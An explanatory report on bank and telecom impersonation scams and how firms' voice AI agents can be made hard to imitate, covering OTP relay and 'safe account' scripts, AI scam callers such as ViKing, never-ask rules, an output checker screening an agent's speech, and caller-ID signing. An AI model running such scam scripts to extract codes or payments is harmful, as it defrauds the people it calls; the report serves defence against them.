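# Making banks' and telecoms' AI phone agents hard for scammers to impersonate

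## How impersonation calls work and what voice AI changes

Bank impersonation is a telephone fraud in which a criminal poses as the victim's bank to get money or the means of taking it. Security researchers call fraud by phone call "vishing", short for voice phishing, and criminals who commit it also pose as telecom companies, the police and tax offices. Revolut (2025), a company that offers accounts through a phone app, defines impersonation scams as those that end with the victim sending money or sharing sensitive details.

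Banks and telecoms have meanwhile begun to use voice AI agents to talk to their customers. A voice AI agent holds a spoken conversation by phone or app on a firm's behalf, using a language model to work out the replies and synthetic speech to voice them. A legitimate agent is one that a bank or telecom has authorised to speak for it. A scam agent is run by criminals and claims to speak for a bank or telecom. The two may sound exactly alike to a customer. The practical question is whether a legitimate agent can do, refuse to do or prove something that customers can learn to recognise and a scam agent cannot reproduce.

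In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, warned that bank impersonation causes higher losses than any other kind of impersonation scam. It took that ranking from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and gave no dollar figure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes figures for related categories. In 2025 it received more than 80,000 complaints about tech-support and government impersonation, with reported losses above $2.9 billion. In 2024 it received 859,532 complaints about all kinds of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion (Ashraf, 2026, *Synthetic Trust Attacks*). These figures exclude losses that victims didn't report.

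### One call, from the first ring to the theft

A typical impersonation call appears to come from a number the customer trusts. Scammers achieve this through caller-ID spoofing, which means making a phone display a number other than the one the call comes from. Spoofing is possible because the caller's own equipment supplies the displayed number. Businesses have legitimate reasons to set that number, such as showing one main number for a call centre with hundreds of lines. Internet telephony gives criminals the same control, and if the customer has saved the bank's number as a contact, the phone will show the bank's name. Some phone companies now attach a cryptographic signature to the calling number, which makes it harder to fake, but others let spoofed calls through. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine for a provider that had allowed tens of thousands of calls from fake banks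 to reach the public.

The caller then reports a suspicious payment or a strange login and says that the customer must act now. In a recording that the FCC published as an example, a voice claims to be the automated security system of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports a request to change the account's password, and tells anyone who did not make that request to press 1. Shannon Brown, who works on scam intelligence at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains in CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026) that people who hear their money is at risk start asking how to fix the problem without asking whether there is one. Brown adds that the criminals often don't know whether their target is a customer of the bank they name. They send their messages in bulk and work on whoever responds.

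The caller next uses personal details to gain the customer's trust. CommBank describes scammers reciting the first six digits of the customer's card, which sounds like inside knowledge. Knowing these digits proves little, because criminals can find them in public sources. They often identify the bank and the type of card, so many cards share them. The FCC describes a more elaborate story, in which the caller claims that the bank is working with a government agency that is investigating the customer's account.

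Once the customer trusts the caller, the caller makes one of two main kinds of request. The first is for secrets, such as a client number, a password, a full card number and, above all, a one-time passcode (OTP). An OTP is a short code, valid once and briefly, that a firm sends to a customer to confirm a sign-in or a payment. It is meant to stop a thief who has stolen a password but doesn't have the customer's phone. But the bank's computer checks only that the right digits arrive in time, not who typed them. Criminals exploit this with a simple relay attack, in which they pass messages between a customer and the real firm. The criminal enters the customer's password on the bank's real website, the bank texts a real code to the customer, and the caller asks the customer to read it out, perhaps to "cancel" the suspicious payment. The text is authentic and arrives exactly when the caller said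 it would. The criminal then types in the code, takes over the account and empties it.

In the other version, the caller wants the customer to make a payment. The caller says the customer's money is in danger and tells the customer to move it to a "safe account" that the bank has set up, or to convert it into gold or cryptocurrency. The customer enters the account details the caller dictates into the banking app and sends the money to the criminals.

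In a variant that CommBank calls the callback scam, the customer receives a text or email about a problem, with a number to ring. Calling a number feels more careful than clicking on a link, and Brown thinks this is part of why the trick works. The customer hears hold music and an automated voice with a menu of options, then reaches a "specialist". Because the customer makes the call, the scammer does not need to spoof a number, and any protection that relies on the number shown for an incoming call will miss the scam.

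### Two kinds of theft

A tool that stops one of these thefts may do nothing about the other. A criminal who steals credentials poses first as the bank to the customer, and then as the customer to the bank. The bank can act against the second impersonation without the customer having to notice anything. For example, if signing in depends on a cryptographic key that stays inside the customer's phone, the customer has no password or code to read out, however convincing the caller is.

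In authorised payment fraud, the scammer tricks the victim into making the payment personally, so the scammer doesn't have to impersonate the customer to the bank. The bank sees the right person, on the usual phone, with the right password, sending money on purpose. A stronger login will only confirm the customer's identity. The remaining defences are for the bank to examine the payment itself (who receives it, how large it is, whether it is out of character) and for the customer to doubt the caller.

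Ashraf describes a January 2024 case in which a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like several colleagues and then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly $25.6 million). Criminals had assembled the conference from pre-recorded deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people. Checking the employee's identity would not have prevented the transfers, because the employee was genuine.

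The two kinds of theft sometimes overlap. Some callers persuade the customer to install remote-access software, which lets the criminal operate the customer's computer. And a customer who reads out a code that approves a payment has taken part in it without sending the money. The distinction still holds up well in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026), which labels 35,340 scammer utterances from 5,645 Chinese scam calls by tactic: building trust, applying psychological pressure, gathering information, directing the victim to move money, or cutting the victim off from family, bank and police. It treats information gathering and the demand for money as separate harms that call for separate interventions.

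By their counts, about 86% of the calls reached the stage of gathering information and only about 6% reached a demand for money. Of the calls that demanded money, about 36% did so without first asking for any information. Customers who had learned only to guard their passcodes would hear nothing wrong in those calls. The proportions deserve little weight, because a language model wrote the calls and the mix reflects what it produced, not what criminals do. The finding that a caller can demand money without asking for any secrets is more reliable, and it fits the "safe account" story that both CommBank and the FCC describe.

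### Who proves what to whom

Banks have long checked customers' identities on phone calls, but customers have no accepted way to check that they are speaking to the bank. Deloitte, the consulting firm, observes in its work on bank call centres that people who ring their bank about a difficult problem commonly have to verify their identity before they can explain it. This asymmetry does little harm on an inbound call, one the customer makes to the firm, if the customer got the number from a bank card or statement, because dialling a known number is itself a check on who answers.

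On an outbound call, the firm calls the customer and asks the same questions, but the protection is gone. Gradient Labs' *Transaction monitoring* describes an AI agent that contacts bank customers when a payment looks suspicious, verifies their identity, collects an answer and closes the case. The bank has good reason to verify identity, since it would be reckless to discuss an account with whoever picks up. But the customer gets a call from a stranger who mentions a suspicious payment and asks for proof of identity, which is also how a scam call begins.

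Convin, another voice software company, goes further by listing an OTP sent by text or email during the call among the ways its voicebots can identify a customer. A bank that adopted this would be teaching its customers to give codes to an automated voice on the phone, which is the habit a scam agent needs. Both examples are vendors' descriptions of what their products can do, not evidence of how many banks work this way. They do show that a bank can make its own calls harder to distinguish from fraud by automating its old security questions.

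### Where banks and telecoms already use voice AI

The best-documented agents answer calls rather than place them. Revolut uses one from ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, as its first line of voice support in the UK and Europe. ElevenLabs says the service covers more than 4 million customers in over 30 languages, answers questions with live account data and, where possible, handles disputed card payments from start to finish. Revolut's privacy notice for its AI assistants describes a voice assistant that customers in some countries can reach through the app. Customers whose plan includes phone support can ask it for a human. Neither ElevenLabs' description nor the notice mentions the agent calling anyone. But Sifted, a publication that covers European start-ups, found a Revolut job advertisement that mentioned AI-driven outbound sales agents, so the company has at least considered using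 AI to place calls.

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its inbound enquiries line in June 2025, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot finds out what a caller wants and passes harder cases to a specialist. National Technology's *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI* reports that the bank then announced it would cut 45 jobs. It backed down after the finance workers' union replied that call volumes were rising, not falling. Deutsche Telekom announced in January 2026 that it would soon let customers speak to AI agents through its app or by phone, with the customer starting the conversation, as at Commonwealth Bank, according to The Decoder's *Deutsche Telekom puts Elevenlabs AI on the phone to handle customer calls*.

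The callback scam suggests that inbound agents also matter to impersonation. CommBank warns of a fake line where an automated voice sorts callers and then passes them to a "specialist", much as the bank's real line now does. As more firms answer calls with software, fewer people will find it odd to call a number from a text message and hear an unfamiliar synthetic voice.

AI agents that call customers are arriving too, though the evidence is thinner. SME Connect (2026), an Indian business site, reports that one company's collection bots remind borrowers of upcoming or missed payments on behalf of ICICI Bank, HDFC Bank and Yes Bank. In Bajaj Finance's *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), management said the Indian lender paid out about 16 billion rupees of loans through its "AI call center" between October and December 2025, but did not specify whether the software called customers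 or customers called in. In the United States, Glia (2026), a supplier of software to banks, launched a product in June 2026 that contacts customers of community banks and credit unions by voice and text to attract deposits and chase late loans. The launch is little evidence of how many such calls customers receive.

If this pattern holds, the first AI calls that many people get from a real bank will be about selling and debt collection. This is an awkward start, because customers hear in a collection call that something is wrong with an account and that money should move soon. Customers who get used to cooperating with such calls develop a habit that criminals can exploit.

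### What a voice can prove

Criminals can use the same technology, and it offers them the same savings it offers banks. SME Connect cites industry estimates that an AI collection agent can make at least 20 times as many calls as a human agent and costs 40 to 60% less. That suits frauds that depend on reaching huge numbers of people and talking at length to the few who respond. This use is no longer speculative. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on ViKing, an experimental system that connected a language model and synthetic speech to phone lines. ViKing's automated calls drew sensitive information from people at substantial rates. Ashraf cites a study of romance scams in which 46% of targets complied with an AI agent, compared with 18% for human operators. Those conversations lasted a week, however, and a bank impersonator has to succeed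 much faster, so the gap may not carry over.

Bhatti and colleagues tested whether people can tell human scam callers from synthetic ones. They wrote four call openings, about a bank fraud, a tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Two American men recorded every script, once calmly and once urgently, and a commercial speech generator produced matching versions in two male voices. That gave 16 clips, half human and half synthetic. The researchers wrote the "uh"s, pauses and small repetitions into the scripts so that both sets of clips contained the same stumbles. Then 22 people in the United States heard all 16 clips in random order, with one replay allowed for each, and labelled each clip AI, human or unsure.

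Listeners got 132 of 352 judgements right (37.5%), with individual scores ranging from 2 to 14 out of 16 clips. Bhatti and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as worse than chance. They use a 50% benchmark but count every "unsure" as a wrong answer, and a person choosing blindly among the three options would be right only a third of the time. Their sensitivity measure, which compares how often listeners said "AI" to synthetic clips with how often they said it to human ones, is a better guide. It was near zero, meaning that listeners could barely tell the two apart.

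Listeners did especially badly on the four bank-fraud clips. The most common answer for both synthetic versions was "human" (73% for the calm one, 59% for the urgent one), and for both human versions it was "AI" (68% for the urgent one). For three of the four clips, the most common confidence rating was "very confident". Listeners explained that they took hesitation and emotion as signs of a person, and smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. But the synthetic clips were designed to include hesitation and emotion, and some of the human speakers sounded rather flat. Some listeners instead labelled a clip AI because banks use automated systems. Previous security training made little difference. The 41% of participants who had taken part in an awareness programme still got an average of 9.6 clips wrong.

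The test used only 22 listeners, two human speakers and one speech generator, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The listeners also didn't converse with the voices, and a live exchange might expose a slow or clumsy agent. But the general finding is consistent with a meta-analysis that Ashraf cites, which found that people spot deepfakes of all kinds with about 55.5% accuracy, slightly better than chance.

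Even if customers could always tell a synthetic voice from a human one, they would not know whether a call was from their bank, because banks now use synthetic voices and many scammers are people. A bank could give its agent one distinctive, well-advertised voice, but any criminal could record that voice and imitate it with widely available software.

### A test for signs that customers could rely on

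To work, a sign that a call is genuine must be one that customers notice and impostors cannot produce, and its absence must make customers stop.

Customers notice most of the familiar features of a bank call, such as the number on the screen, the correct card digits, the hold music and the professional manner, but criminals reproduce all of them. Conversely, a cryptographic proof might be impossible to forge and still protect nobody if it appears in a corner of the screen where a frightened customer never looks.

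The third condition is the easiest to forget. A sign that reassures people when it is present may not alarm them when it is missing, as it will be on an impostor's call. If no criminal could copy a sign, half of a bank's customers knew about it, and half of those hung up when it was missing, it would stop the scam for one customer in four. The other three would carry on with the call, two of them unaware that anything was missing.

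## The case for requests the real agent never makes

A never-ask rule is a firm's public promise never to make a given request on a call. Customers can then listen for something a scam call contains, instead of having to notice that a sign of a genuine call is missing. They hear the request just before they would act on it, when a warning is most useful.

Such promises are already common. The American Bankers Association, the trade body for US banks, relaunched its #BanksNeverAskThat campaign in October 2025. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, banks relaunch fraud-fighting education campaigns* (2025), more than 2,500 banks have taken part in it or its companion campaign, #PracticeSafeChecks.

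To keep such a promise, a firm has to do little more than refrain from making the requests. The promise needs no app, data connection or new equipment, so it works on any phone. That makes it attractive for mobile money (accounts that a telecom runs and customers use from a phone), since many of those customers have only a basic handset. Customers also don't have to judge whether a voice is human or synthetic, which Bhatti and colleagues' listeners found so hard, because the request is equally suspicious from either.

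The main argument, though, is that the rule forbids the request the fraud depends on. A scam agent can copy the familiar features of a bank's call, but it can't leave out the request, because that is how it gets the money or the account. An impostor who made none of the requests on a complete list would get some personal details for a later attempt, but no money.

Many people don't know which requests their bank would never make. Barclays (2021) listed seven requests it never makes and reported a poll of 2,039 people. Of those polled, 12% said they would give their PIN to someone they thought was from their bank, and 25% said they were likely to help with an internal bank investigation, a common cover story for scams. Among people aged 31 to 40, 43% said they would move money to a "safe account" if their bank asked, compared with 4% of those aged 61 to 70. These are answers to hypothetical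 questions in a bank's press release, and it is reasonable to want to do what your own bank asks. A published rule can correct mistaken beliefs about what a bank might ask, but experiments on live calls are better evidence of whether people act on the rule.

### What the published lists cover

The lists vary widely in scope. Metrobank, a bank in the Philippines, promises that its staff will never ask for OTPs or passwords "under any circumstance". ASB (2026), a New Zealand bank, issued its list during a wave of calls in which scammers asked for verification codes or sent people to fake bank websites, and the list matches those two methods. Monzo, a British app-based bank, lists ten things it will never do on a call.

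| Request made on a call | Metrobank | ASB | Monzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out a one-time code | Never | Never | Not named, though "any personal information" may cover it |
| Reveal a password or PIN | Never (passwords) | Never (both) | Never (PIN; customers have no password) |
| Move money or make a payment | Not covered | Not covered | Never |
| Accept a notification on the phone | Not covered | Not covered | Never |
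| Install software or allow remote access | Not covered | Not covered, but never asks customers to type in a web address | Never asks customers to download another app |
| Ignore a fraud warning | Not covered | Not covered | Never |

A customer who has learned only "my bank never asks for an OTP" has no defence against the "safe account" story. That rule also doesn't cover app approvals. Barclays' *Vishing and smishing* describes criminals who set up payments themselves and then ask the customer to "complete the process" by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint reader, which authorises the theft. Lloyds Bank's *Passcode scams* warns of callers who ask the customer to approve a payment in the app, supposedly to stop a fraud or secure the account. A criminal with remote access can read codes off the customer's screen without asking for them.

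The OTP rule will also cover less as banks stop texting codes. *#JanganKenaScam* (Wong, 2024) reports that the anti-scam measures of Malaysia's two bank associations include replacing texted codes. If an approval button replaces the code, scammers will ask people to press the button.

The wording of these promises also matters. The US bank Wells Fargo promises in *Identify and avoid bank imposter scams* that it will never ask customers to send money to anyone, "including yourself", to protect the money or fix a problem. Those two words cover the "safe account" scam, in which the victim believes that the new account is their own. Revolut (2026) and Monzo go further and say they will never ask for a payment for any reason.

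A ten-item list is hard to remember during an alarming call. A shorter version could name the four actions that scammers need: "On a call, we will never ask you to tell us a code or password, move money, approve anything or install anything." This wording is a suggestion, not any firm's published rule. A lender whose AI agent takes payments when it phones borrowers could not honestly adopt it unless the agent only reminded them what they owe and left them to pay later, through a route they already use.

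Some firms also make promises about how their staff will behave on calls. The British mobile operator O2 says in *OTAC scams are the latest kind of fraud to watch out for* that its staff will never pressure customers into a quick decision or get angry if they want to hang up and call back. (OTAC is O2's name for a one-time code.) A scammer can get around the first promise by keeping the pressure just below the level that alarms people. The promise about hanging up is more useful because a customer can test it by saying "I'll ring you back" and listening to the response.

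### Why exceptions ruin a rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a request reveals about a caller:

P(scam | request) = P(request | scam) × P(scam) ÷ P(request)

P(request) is the share of all calls, real and fake, that contain the request. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the calls claiming to come from a bank are scams and that 80% of scam calls ask for a code. Out of 1,000 calls, 50 are scams and 40 of those ask for a code.

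If real agents ask for a code on 20% of their calls, 190 of the 950 real calls contain the request. Adding the 40 scam calls that contain it makes 230, so a customer who hears the request has a 17% chance of being on a scam call. If real agents ask on only 0.1% of calls, about one real call contains the request, and the chance of a scam is 98%. The scammers behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the bank's own agents ask for a code.

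The rule quickly becomes less useful as exceptions increase. If real agents make the request on 1% of calls, a call that includes it has an 81% chance of being a scam. If they make it on 5% of calls, the chance falls to 46%, so customers who treat the request as a sign of a scam will be wrong more often than right.

Scammers can respond by asking for codes less often. If only 10% of scam calls included such a request, while real agents still asked on 0.1% of calls, a request would still mean an 84% chance of a scam, and customers would be right to hang up. But the rule would expose only 5 of the 50 scam calls instead of 40, because the other 45 callers would ask for something else. Real agents' strict adherence to the rule makes a request a reliable warning, but catching more scams requires a rule that covers more of the things scammers ask for.

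Customers learn from experience in a similar way, without doing this arithmetic. Someone who read a code to a real agent last month has good reason to stay calm when a caller asks for one today. That experience comes from every firm the person deals with, so a bank that never asks for codes still suffers if its customers' phone company does.

### Firms that ask for codes

Real firms do ask for codes, mostly when customers call them. T-Mobile's *One Time PIN (OTP)* sets out the procedure for the US operator's phone staff. If the system has not already recognised the caller's phone, the agent texts a six-digit code, valid for three minutes, and enters the code the customer gives back. If a customer instead reports receiving a call from "T-Mobile" that asked for a code, staff must record the number and file an incident report.

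BECU, a US credit union, explains this distinction to its members in *Security Verification Codes*. Its staff may ask members to read back a code when the member has made contact, but BECU will never contact members and ask for one. SFCU, another credit union, tells members that "it's ok to be suspicious" if it calls them, and that they can hang up and call back. It also says that if they call its correct number, it will ask for a one-time passcode and they can safely give it.

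This rule has a good security argument behind it. A firm has to identify the people who ring it, and a code sent to the customer's registered phone is better evidence than a birthday. A customer who has dialled the right number is unlikely to reach a scammer. In terms of the Bayes example, the firm keeps its request rate at zero on outbound calls and accepts a higher rate on inbound calls, where the risk is lower.

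But customers have to remember which kind of call they are on, and callback scams make that hard to tell. A person who rings the number in a fraudulent text believes they have called the bank, so the exception seems to apply. SFCU guards against this by allowing the exception only when the customer has called the right number, and BECU tells members never to call numbers in unsolicited messages. Each safeguard adds a condition that a worried customer must remember.

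The wording can also vary within one firm. The text message that carries BECU's code for online card purchases includes the sentence "We will never ask for this code." Yet BECU's *Member Account Security* says staff may ask for a one-time security code when a member calls "for any reason". Both statements can be true, because the codes serve different purposes, but members have to know which code they are looking at. The US telecom company AT&T also words its promise in two ways in *Protect your account from fraud or scams*. It first promises not to contact customers and ask for a PIN or code, then promises more narrowly not to ask them to read back a code "used to sign in as you". Customers can't tell what a code will unlock, so they can't tell whether the narrower promise covers it.

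Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre tells the public that no legitimate company will ever ask for a one-time code over the phone. This would be good advice if companies followed it, but real agents at T-Mobile and BECU do ask for them. A customer who believes the advice will eventually get such a request, and may conclude that the official warnings are exaggerated. Xapo Bank even asks for codes on calls it makes itself. Its representative reads out a code that the customer can check in the app, then asks the customer to read out a second one. The first code gives the customer some evidence about the caller, but the second still gets people used to reading codes aloud to someone who has called them.

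British banks show that firms can tighten their rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published a comparison of banks' fraud controls using information from March 2020. Barclays, Lloyds, Halifax and Metro Bank all told customers not to share a code with anyone except the bank or its staff. A rule with that exception doesn't protect against impersonation, because the scammer claims to be the bank. HSBC told customers never to share a code with anyone, "including us". According to its entry, Bank of Ireland let customers tell "a Bank ABC colleague", which looks like an unfilled placeholder and suggests that several banks had adapted the same template.

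Lloyds Bank's *How we protect you* now lists one-time passcodes among the things the bank will never ask customers to tell it. This is a move in the right direction, but the bank's *Banking Fraud Control Comparison Data* contains the old exception and can still mislead anyone who finds it.

#### Partial details

Some firms promise not to ask for secrets but still ask for part of one. Virgin Media O2, the British telecom group, says it will never ask for passwords or "other personal security info". But it also says that it asks Virgin Media customers for three random characters of their memorable word, while O2, its mobile brand, never calls to ask for passwords or security information. Monzo promises never to ask for "any personal information" on a call but also says it always goes through security questions first. The Malaysian associations are more precise, ruling out requests for card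 numbers, passwords and codes, though Wong reports that banks checking a suspicious payment may ask for the last four digits of a customer's identity card number.

An impostor can ask for partial details too, and the answers may help with the next call. It is also hard for a customer under pressure to share only part of a secret, because a scammer who has obtained three characters can claim that the system rejected them and ask for three more.

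A firm that wanted to stop asking for codes would need another way to identify inbound callers. T-Mobile's *Account verification* describes two. The company's network can recognise a call from the customer's own handset, which T-Mobile says verifies customers most of the time. These callers don't have to read out a code, but they still have to say their account PIN. Customers who make contact while signed in to the app need no further check. Those who call from someone else's phone, or who are roaming abroad, still need a code.

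### Building the rule into a voice AI agent

Barclays documents that its automated fraud calls ask customers to choose their date of birth from a list and confirm up to five recent transactions. A fixed script can easily keep a promise never to ask for anything else because it contains no other questions. A language model composes each reply as it goes, so it might ask for a code because the conversation drifted that way or because many of the call-centre dialogues in its training data include that question. An instruction not to ask reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, so a bank that has promised never to ask needs controls outside the model.

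Four such controls follow from how voice agents work. They are design reasoning, not a description of any bank's system.

A voice AI agent acts through tools, which are functions in the bank's software that the model can call, such as "look up payment" or "freeze card". On outbound calls, the bank can leave out any tool that accepts a code or password, sends a code, creates a payment or triggers an approval request in the app. The T-Mobile guidance shows why this matters, because staff there must ask the customer for a code to fill in a box. Without that box, a mistaken request achieves nothing, and nobody has a commercial reason to keep the question in the script. The agent could still ask for a code, so this control limits the damage but doesn't enforce the promise that it never will.

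Many voice agents produce text first and then convert it to speech, so a separate program can check each sentence before it is spoken and block any that breaks the rule. Searching for words such as "passcode" would miss "What are the six numbers we just sent you?" and would also block the warning "Never tell anyone your passcode." The checker therefore has to judge meaning, probably with a second model. It also needs the last few exchanges as context, because a request can be split between two sentences that each seem harmless ("You should have a text from us." "What does it say?"). When it blocks a sentence, the agent can say a pre-approved one instead. Each check adds a short delay to the conversation. Some newer models generate speech directly, without a text stage. A bank using one would have to transcribe the audio before playing it or accept a weaker control.

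**Interrupting the customer.** Some customers will offer a code without being asked, because other firms have trained them to. The agent should cut in after the first two or three digits, say that it doesn't need the code and delete the digits from the recording and transcript. Letting the customer finish would do no immediate harm on a genuine call, but it would teach them that reading codes to a voice on the phone is normal. The agent will sometimes irritate customers by interrupting them when they are giving a date or an amount. It can reduce these errors by checking whether the bank has just sent that customer a code.

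Before launch, the bank can test the agent on recorded customer speech and simulated customers, including confused ones and ones who insist on reading out a code. It should then keep checking live calls, and repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or its instructions. To show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule on fewer than 0.1% of calls, testers need about 3,000 calls with no violations. Even with a rate below 0.1%, a bank that makes a million calls a year could have up to 1,000 that break the rule.

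The rule must also apply to employees who work alongside the agent. If the agent never asks for a code but transfers the customer to an employee who does, the customer will remember that the bank asked for one.

### A fraud-alert call, line by line

The call below is an invented example that combines documented practices with design reasoning. In it, a £240 card payment to an electronics shop looks out of character for the customer. The bank puts the payment on hold before its agent calls, so the agent has no reason to hurry the customer.

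The agent begins: "This is the automated assistant from Example Bank, about a card payment. You can hang up now and ring the number on your card. The payment will stay on hold." ASB, SFCU and O2 all tell customers that they may hang up and call back. This design puts the invitation in the opening line so that people hear it before they have answered a question or started to worry. The agent doesn't read out a number, because a scam agent would read out its own. If Barclays' automated service can't reach a customer, it leaves a message with a number to call, which a cautious person would have to check elsewhere.

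The agent then states the rule: "I will never ask you for a code or password, or to move money, approve anything or install anything. If a caller does, hang up." The rule is there so that customers will recognise a breach, on this call or another, but hearing it doesn't prove that the call is genuine. *Bank phishing based on real bank's fraud prevention approaches*, a post by rjd185 on a British consumer forum, describes a scam robocall that imitated Barclays, warned about scams and promised not to ask for confidential information. The call then read out three possible months and years of birth, one of them correct, and described the same fake payment as an earlier text message. This is one person's account, but it shows that a scam agent can recite the rule and copy the identity check.

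The agent then asks, "Did you try to pay £240 at an electronics shop today? Please say yes, no or not sure." It skips the date-of-birth question that Barclays uses, so the customer gives no personal details to an incoming caller. The drawback is that whoever answers the phone learns about one payment. Because the agent doesn't check identity, anyone who answers can stop a payment, but a payment can't be released by voice alone.

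If the customer says no, the agent replies, "Thank you. I've cancelled that payment and frozen your card. You don't need to move any money." Monzo promises never to tell callers that their money is in danger, and Barclays promises never to say that an account is at risk, so a fraud alert should calmly report what happened and what the bank has done. If the customer says yes, the agent says, "Thank you. To release it, please ring the number on your card when it suits you." This is less convenient than BECU's text alerts, which let members confirm card activity by replying YES or NO.

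Suppose the customer now says that a code has just arrived and starts to read it. The agent interrupts: "Please stop there. I don't need that code, and you shouldn't read it to anyone." A code that the customer didn't request may mean that someone else is trying to get into the account, so the agent also alerts the fraud team. According to Rawsthorne, O2's head of fraud, the company sends a separate message before each code, warning customers not to read it to unexpected callers.

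If a customer asks how to be sure that the call is really from the bank, the honest answer is, "You can't be sure from this call. Please hang up, wait a few minutes and ring the number on your card." Virgin Media O2 also advises waiting a few minutes. Commenters on rjd185's post explain that a scammer who stayed on the line could sometimes keep a landline connected after the victim hung up, so the victim's next call went back to the scammer. Calling from a different phone avoids this.

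The agent then ends the call without transferring the customer to anyone. This departs from documented practice at Barclays and BECU, which both connect customers to a person if they don't recognise a transaction. The scam call that rjd185 received also led to a person. The robocaller kept to its script, then a human operator took over and said the customer would now have to go through security. If the real agent never transfers an outbound call, customers can treat any such transfer as a reason to hang up.

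## The case for verifying callers in the telephone network

A never-ask rule helps only after the customer has answered and the caller has made a forbidden request. Telecom regulators and many carriers (the companies that connect phone calls) want to verify the caller before the phone rings. They see spoofing as a fault in the network that carriers should fix. Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Spoofing Against Spoofing* that once the first carrier accepts a false number, later carriers pass it on without checking it. A carrier that did check could block or label the call before the customer heard the scammer's story about a suspicious payment.

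Firms that phone their customers also have a reason to want caller verification. Wang and colleagues cite a YouGov finding that nearly 90% of people don't answer calls from unknown numbers, which means many genuine fraud alerts go unanswered.

### How a carrier signs a call

The main system is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for attaching a digital signature to a phone call. (The acronyms stand for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs.) Large US carriers have had to use it since June 2021, and Canadian carriers since November 2021. Ofcom, the UK's telecom regulator, decided in February 2024 not to adopt it for the time being.

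A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose a bank's AI agent phones a customer. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a set of proposals for tightening the system, describes what should happen next:

1. The bank's carrier receives the call, along with the number the bank wants to display.
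2. The carrier decides how much it knows about the caller and chooses one of three attestation levels: A, B or C.
3. It puts the displayed number, its own name and the level into a small block of data, signs the block with its private key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
4. Any carriers in between pass the signed data along.
5. The customer's carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the result to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

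The signed data also include the number the agent is calling, so a criminal can't copy the signature onto a call to somebody else.

| Level | What the signing carrier states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the displayed number | A bank calls from a number that the same carrier assigned to it |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | A bank's AI supplier calls through its own carrier and displays the bank's number |
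| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arrives from a foreign carrier |

When a bank buys its voice AI from a supplier, legitimate calls could get only Level B, the middle grade, because the supplier's carrier may have no record that the supplier is allowed to display the bank's number. One remedy is for the carrier that assigned the number to issue a delegate certificate showing who else may use it. The FCC proposes to accept these certificates from some phone providers and asks whether other businesses should be able to use them too.

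Only approved carriers can sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for approval in the United States, and 11 certification authorities issue the certificates that carriers need to sign. The certificates expire, so carriers must keep showing that they are entitled to them.

### What appears on the customer's screen

All of this happens between carriers, and customers learn the result only if their phone displays it. A tick alone shows that the caller is authorised to use the number, but not whose number it is.

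Branded calling adds a name, a logo or a reason for the call, such as "Example Bank, fraud alert". Traditional caller names are unreliable for this because, according to Wang and colleagues, users can set them freely, subject to basic checks such as length. A newer format called Rich Call Data puts the name and logo inside the data that the carrier signs. Someone still has to check that the name is true. In the scheme run by CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, a firm lists every number it wants to use and warrants that it has the right to use them. The list is then checked against outside databases.

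The FCC proposed rules for these displays in October 2025. According to Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners*, a carrier that showed customers an A-level mark would also have to show at least a verified name. A carrier that showed neither would still comply, so customers could not conclude much from a missing name.

Competing systems could add to the confusion. The trade associations INCOMPAS and CCA warned the FCC that proprietary branding products could split the market, according to *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software.

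Since September 2026, Banco do Brasil has used a service called *origem verificada* ("verified origin") to verify its calls from 4003-3001, the number its branches and customer-service departments use to phone people. Anatel, the Brazilian telecom regulator, developed the technology. According to *BB passa a usar tecnologia de origem verificada em ligações* (Máximo, 2026), the customer's carrier checks a signature linked to the bank's number before the call reaches the customer, and the phone can then show that the bank is calling. Customers don't have to pay or install an app.

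In tests, the share of calls that customers answered rose by about 30%. Banco do Brasil made an average of 1.5 million outbound calls a month in 2025, so such an increase would be worth a lot to the bank. But the figure measures how willing people are to pick up. It doesn't measure fraud or show what customers do when a call arrives without the label. The display varies with the handset and the carrier, and the bank recommends a 4G or 5G connection for the service to work fully, so a call with no label may be a genuine call to an older phone. The bank still publishes a list of things it never asks customers for and tells them to hang up if they have doubts.

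### Numbers reserved for one purpose

A do-not-originate list contains numbers that firms use only to receive calls. Any call that displays one of them is fake, so carriers can block it without checking a signature. The number on the back of a bank card is often a good candidate because, as Wang and colleagues note, banks in many countries never call from it. Ofcom keeps such a list, although UK operators had no legal duty to follow it in 2023.

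Banco do Brasil and Google applied the same idea to handsets in November 2026. The bank uses 4004-0001 only for inbound calls, so Google now blocks calls to Android phones that display that number. Máximo (2026), in *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas*, reports that this stopped more than 77,000 calls in the first week. At that rate, Google would block about a third of a million calls a month, or roughly one for every four or five the bank itself makes. The figure comes from the bank and counts calls, not victims. But blocking has an advantage over labels because it protects customers who know nothing about it.

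Scammers can respond to the block by displaying a different number. The obvious choice is 4003-3001, which differs from the blocked number by only two digits. The bank can't block 4003-3001 because it makes calls from it, but signatures can distinguish those calls from fake ones. The bank therefore needs to block the first number and sign its calls from the second.

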